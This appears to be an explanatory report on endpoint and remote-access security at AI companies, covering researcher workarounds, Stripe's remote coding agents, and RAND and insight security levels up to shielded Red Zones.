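Suppose a researcher needs a chart for a talk in an hour, but the approved export takes a day, so she photographs the screen with her phone. The phone copies the picture to her personal cloud account, where it may stay for years, and the company doesn't know the copy exists. On her old laptop, the chart would have been on an encrypted drive that the company could inspect and erase.

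Personal accounts carry a similar risk. A researcher who finds the approved AI assistant too limited may paste her code and an error message into a personal chatbot account. If the queue for chips is long, she may upload her training script to a commercial notebook service and run a small experiment there. Both actions put algorithmic insights in an account where the company has no logs, can't require a security key and can't cancel the login when she leaves.

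Personal computers are even worse because they can give an attacker a way back in, as the LastPass engineer's home computer did. A researcher who installs her own remote-control program in the workspace to reach it from home creates a second gateway that nobody patches.

Blocking prevents some workarounds, but a company can't block a phone camera. It will usually do better by making the approved route faster than the workaround. If exporting a chart takes two minutes, few people will bother to photograph it. The company can also track how long exports and tool requests take, and treat rising delays as a security problem. Staff who admit to a workaround should get help rather than punishment, at least the first time, because otherwise people will stop reporting workarounds.

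### Reported friction at OpenAI

The best-known press account of security slowing an AI company is a July 2025 Financial Times report, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had tightened its internal security. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the report. Under a system called "tenting", only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI also blocked internet connections by default and kept some systems off outside networks.

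These measures reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper, adding that OpenAI later began giving more people access to the particular things they needed. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* also describes frustrated teams and slower collaboration, but it seems to rely on the same reporting. OpenAI told the Financial Times it was investing heavily in security and privacy. Neither article quantifies the delay.

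Most of the reported difficulty came from limits on who could see which project. A company could have the same trouble with ordinary laptops, or avoid much of it with remote workspaces. Remote workspaces may even help, because an administrator can give someone access to a single folder for a week and then withdraw it.

### What coding agents change

Typing lag matters less when researchers use coding agents, because they type less. Stripe's *Minions* describes agents at the company that write code without supervision. An engineer typically starts one with a chat message and reviews the code later. By early 2026, Stripe was merging more than 1,300 of the agents' changes a week, none with any human-written code.

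Stripe's coding agents run on the same kind of remote machine where its engineers now write most of their own code, using editors connected over SSH. Stripe built these machines for people, long before coding agents existed. A new one is ready within ten seconds, and an engineer may have half a dozen running at once.

Stripe found laptops a poor place to run coding agents. Several agents on one laptop can interfere with each other's files, and it is hard to give an agent all of a developer's abilities without also letting it do damage. Stripe's remote machines hold no real customer data and can't connect freely to the internet, so Stripe lets agents work there without asking permission for each step. In this case the restricted environment speeds up the work because agents interrupt engineers less often.

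Because unattended agents run next to the code, distance and dropped connections also matter less. But most AI-assisted work at Stripe still seems to involve a person throughout. According to Stripe's *Developer keynote*, AI assistants helped create more than 57,000 proposed changes in March 2026, up 140% in three months. At a little over 1,000 a week, the unattended agents would account for less than a tenth of these. Engineers working alongside an assistant still scroll and edit, and have to wait for the screen to update.

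Research may also be harder to hand over to agents than Stripe's software work. Stripe has more than three million automated tests that an agent can use to check whether its change broke something. A training experiment can run without errors and still give a misleading result, perhaps because test data leaked into the training data. Someone has to look at the charts, notice that a result is too good and decide what to check next. As agents write more of the code, researchers spend more of their day on this kind of inspection, which depends on sharp images and quick scrolling. A company choosing a remote desktop for researchers in 2026 should test it on charts and long code reviews before testing it for typing lag.

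Agents also add to the cost. Running six workspaces during working hours would cost about $8,000 a year at the price used above, excluding the models. But agents could also reduce the work of moving to remote development. GitHub needed contributors from across the company to undo 14 years of assumptions about Macs, and an agent could now do much of that routine work.

Losing AI agents to a security rule would now hinder researchers far more than losing a favourite editor. At their fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rule out AI code assistants that run outside the organisation's own systems, which most software companies would find very hard to accept. An AI company can run its own model on the same systems as its code, but its researchers would still lose any outside product whose maker won't install it there. OpenAI has its own agent and could move it off laptops, but it had not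 entirely done so by May 2026, when its settings for staff still covered the version that runs on their Macs.

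## What published security levels require of laptops and remote access

Whether these measures are worth their drawbacks depends partly on which attackers a company wants to keep out. A company can let researchers carry ordinary laptops almost anywhere if it only needs to stop a lone professional hacker, but it may have to forbid work in hotels, and eventually at home, to stop a foreign intelligence service. The levels that RAND set for weights (SL1 to SL5) and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set for algorithmic insights (ISL1 to ISL5) show roughly when a company would have to restrict ordinary laptops, work in hotels and work at home.

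### Planning for a laptop in hostile hands

Long before anyone wrote security levels for AI, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) advised planners in the American *Guide to Enterprise Telework, Remote Access, and Bring Your Own Device (BYOD)* to assume that malicious people will get hold of staff laptops and try to recover data from them or use them to enter the network. To protect the data, an organisation can encrypt the whole drive or only the sensitive files, or store nothing sensitive on the laptop. To stop a thief from logging in, it mainly needs strong authentication, preferably with more than one factor.

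Planners should also assume that laptops will catch malware. Souppaya and Scarfone suggest antivirus software, a check on each laptop before it connects, and a separate office network for laptops that staff use elsewhere. They also warned, three years before the Pulse Secure attacks, that an intruder could use a compromised remote-access server to eavesdrop on staff and attack other machines.

Under the guide, organisations can grant access in tiers. A company-owned PC might reach many systems, a personal PC only a few, and a phone only webmail. An organisation can also forbid remote work with particular kinds of information. NIST (2020) summarised this advice in a March bulletin, as many offices were closing. The advice is sensible, but it leaves each organisation to decide how strict to be and doesn't identify which attackers a given set of rules would stop.

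### The levels side by side

Both sets of levels link rules to attackers. Each level includes everything in the levels below it, and each insight level also builds on the matching level for weights. The last row gives the stricter draft standard from the SL5 Task Force.

| Level | Weights (RAND) | Insights (Brass-Gershovich and colleagues) | Could a researcher connect from a hotel? |
|---|---|---|---|
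| 1 | Multi-factor login, antivirus, screens that lock after about a minute | Centrally managed monitoring software on laptops that hold insights | Yes |
| 2 | Weights only on servers; remote access through a VPN with a hardware key; no unprotected Wi-Fi | Insights allowed on laptops that are encrypted and that the company can erase remotely | Yes, on a protected network |
| 3 | Laptops must pass a check before joining the network; no direct reading of weights | Company devices only; controls on clipboard, printing and screen capture; no USB drives | Yes, on a company laptop |
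| 4 | Stripped-down devices such as Chromebooks; only reviewed programs | Remote access only from approved offices; no AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere | Not for insights; no rule on location for weights |
| 5 | Work in person on an isolated network, never alone | No remote work; only secured company premises | No |
| SL5 draft (Thiergart and colleagues) | Every point of access inside a guarded, shielded room with no wireless devices | The same rule for research that could help an adversary catch up | No |

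### Weights leave the laptop first

RAND's ban on storing weights on laptops starts at SL2, the level meant to stop individual professional hackers. Staff can still work with the weights remotely if they connect through a VPN and log in with a hardware security key. They must use the key again for every sensitive action, or at least once a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. Sensitive actions are reading the weights, using code that can reach them, and changing any code or settings that protect them.

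The rule limits what malware can do through a researcher's open session while she is away, because the malware would soon need someone to touch the key. It could still wait until she returned and touched the key for her own work.

The same level prohibits connecting from unprotected Wi-Fi. Many hotel Wi-Fi networks have a login page but no encryption, so a traveller would have to use her phone's connection instead. Staff may not use work laptops for personal activities. RAND also wants the company to make reporting a lost laptop easy and free of blame, so that it can cut off its access quickly.

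At ISL2, laptops may hold algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that keeping weights on servers eliminates whole categories of attack on laptops, but they think isolating insights completely would be extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, so they ask for full-disk encryption and central management instead. They also allow laptops to store insights at ISL3, so a company that moves all its code into remote workspaces goes further than either level requires on this point. That alone doesn't meet either level, because most of the other rules have nothing to do with where the code is.

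SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to include keeping code off laptops, and at that level the measure applies only to code that protects the weights. One of RAND's examples is letting staff read this code through a web page instead of copying it to their own machines. A browser-based editor would fit that description.

### Company laptops only

ISL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and it bans personal devices for AI research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the ban even where a VPN or remote desktop would make a personal computer technically usable. This is much stricter than the 2016 guide, which let personal PCs access a limited set of systems. The LastPass breach is a good argument for the ban, because a remote desktop wouldn't have stopped the keylogger on the engineer's home computer.

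The level also requires controls on the clipboard, printing and screen capture, both on the laptop and in the remote environment. A company may allow exceptions if someone authorises and monitors them. Microsoft's newer defaults for its cloud desktops turn off clipboard and printer sharing, but the company would have to block screen capture separately.

These controls are easier to enforce with pixel streaming than with an SSH terminal or a remote editor, which put real text on the laptop. ISL3 doesn't require a particular design, but a company that wants to meet it with the least effort has a reason to prefer virtual desktops.

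Some of the other rules at this level are less convincing. For example, staff must keep general web browsing apart from research, but they can do this with a separate browser profile, a virtual machine or a second device. A separate profile does little against malware already running on the laptop, so a virtual machine or second device is much better.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also suggest disabling hibernation, because it writes the contents of memory to the drive. A company that does this should tell staff to shut their laptops down before travelling, since a laptop left asleep may be less safe than one with an encrypted hibernation file.

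Technicians must also periodically inspect some devices. They check the firmware and may take the machine apart to look for hidden radios or keyloggers. This is much easier when laptops are interchangeable and store no files.

To protect model weights, RAND requires that the network verify every device has the right security software, encryption and limits on installed programs before letting it connect. Staff devices must install critical security updates within two days, compared with seven days for security updates at SL2. A company that builds its own read-only laptops would have to deliver new versions of the system just as fast, or the network should block the laptops.

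### Approved offices and stripped-down machines

Ordinary laptops are no longer acceptable at the fourth level, which is meant to stop most standard operations by capable states. The rules for protecting weights exclude their operating systems, and the rules for protecting insights bar them from most of the places people take them.

At SL4, RAND calls for every device with sensitive access to have a much smaller attack surface than a standard operating system, and gives Chromebooks and Qubes OS as examples. A simpler machine has fewer flaws and produces fewer harmless anomalies, so the security team can investigate anything unexpected. This is probably the closest the levels come to requiring a thin client.

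Only programs that have passed a thorough security review may run, unless there is an important business need. RAND expects popular machine learning platforms to fail such a review because they depend on so much other software. Moving them from the laptop to a remote workspace wouldn't avoid the review, because the rule covers every device that can access the weights, including remote workspaces.

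The company must also have the code inside its hardware audited. RAND names network cards as a particularly large gap. Every laptop that can connect to a remote workspace contains a network card, so a company may struggle to find a commercial laptop that fully qualifies.

ISL4 restricts where staff can connect from, while RAND's SL4 does not. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow remote access to insights only from a small set of approved, fixed office locations that meet rules on physical security, connectivity and monitoring. They forbid access while travelling or from a shared desk in a coworking space, even if the VPN would work there. The word "office" seems to exclude most homes as well, though a company might be able to approve a properly secured room in one.

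A more secure endpoint doesn't make an insecure location safe. In a hotel room, a hidden camera can record the screen of a zero client as easily as that of an ordinary laptop. ISL4 would also have made it harder for Chen to photograph TSMC's files in an approved office, because it bans personal phones from secure research areas and requires guards or detectors to screen people as they leave.

The approved offices can't have Wi-Fi where people do this work, so a zero client with a network cable is a better fit than a laptop. Working copies of sensitive data must expire automatically. Staff with access to insights also need approval for international travel. At this level, a loan laptop is mostly useful to travellers for email and other work that doesn't involve insights.

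### Inside the room

RAND's SL5 is meant to resist the top-priority attacks of the most capable states. It requires the weights used for training and research to be kept on a completely isolated network. The company may approve outside connections only for uses that are critical to running its products. Anyone who needs access for another reason must come in person, with another authorised person present.

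A remote desktop can't get round this isolation, because RAND allows no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, counting every form of communication. A single desktop stream at 5 megabits a second would use up the whole company's monthly allowance in about 22 hours, or less than three working days.

ISL5 applies a similar rule to research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues forbid remote work on the protected insights, which staff may work on or discuss only on secured company premises. The company might have to house staff on or next to the site. But a company can choose a level for each insight, so it could keep a few of its most valuable projects at ISL5 while researchers on other projects continue to use laptops and remote workspaces, as long as the two groups don't share systems or secrets.

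Thiergart and colleagues describe such premises in the most detail. Their draft covers the most sensitive models, and research and software that could help an adversary build comparable ones. Every machine on the protected network, and every place where someone can use it, must be inside a *Red Zone*, a room built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, and shielding stops radio signals from escaping. The room has no windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from slipping in behind them, and all equipment is wired.

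A thin client could still be useful in a Red Zone. The draft lets the protected network extend to distant offices, such as one in San Francisco, where a researcher could use a thin client to reach a workspace in a data centre hundreds of miles away. The link would pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, for much the same reason that the NSA puts one tunnel inside another. The researcher couldn't connect this way from a hotel, because no hotel room meets the building rules.

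Keeping data off endpoints may also make the office easier to run, because staff have less to lock up each night. Under the draft, guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is accessible in the room, but have 15 minutes if staff lock it in approved containers when they leave.

The rules about people may be harder to work under than the rules about buildings. Only staff who have passed the highest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and those at the second-highest level must be escorted throughout. Two authorised people must be present at all times, so nobody could check on a training run alone. Since researchers can reach the network only from these rooms, the company would have to put most of them through its most intrusive vetting or employ many escorts.

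Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, or whether long-distance links between weight enclaves can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If those links can't, the link to a distant office would also be in doubt, and researchers might have to work in the same building as their workspaces.

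### Expert judgement, not test results

These levels are informed estimates. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues interviewed eight experts and held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten people attended and ten more contributed to separately. Participants rated how feasible each kind of attack was, from 1 to 5, and how well each defence would work. Neither study tested the levels by attacking a company set up to meet one.

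The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the first two security levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The ban on keeping weights on laptops therefore has broad support, but a company that rules out remote work is relying on a much more contested judgement.

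Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". They estimate what a company would probably need to protect a particular insight from a particular kind of attacker, and the company decides whether to try. Letting people work from hotels therefore breaks no rule, but a company that allows it shouldn't claim to be at ISL4.

RAND accepts that a company may reach the same goals with somewhat different measures from those it lists. It also warns that extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Buying everyone a zero client, for example, doesn't offset an unpatched gateway or a poorly vetted administrator.

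### What the levels cost in freedom

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to be a minimal burden. At ISL3 staff would notice the restrictions, but defence contractors and other security-conscious firms already work under similar ones. ISL4 and ISL5 are likely to "fundamentally reshape how organizations operate". They expect security to conflict with productivity more for insights than for weights, because insights are so widely spread that protecting them means restricting much more of the working day.

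Some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from intelligence agencies considered them essential for defending against states. The intelligence veterans have probably seen more of the attacks these rooms protect against, but they may also be used to employers who care less about cost and speed.

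At SL5, the top level, the rules hold even during an emergency. RAND says staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix a critical fault, even if the system is down. A less protected company might allow temporary exceptions during an outage.

The strictest measures also take the longest to prepare. The SL5 Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a concrete roadmap among the group's main deliverables. Six months isn't enough to design and build a shielded office, so Thiergart and colleagues devote their first draft to work that must begin years ahead. Remote workspaces can shorten another part of the move to SL5. A researcher whose code is already in a data centre can move from her laptop to a desk in a guarded room without tracking down copies of her work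 on old machines. The company would still have to bring her workspace inside the protected network.
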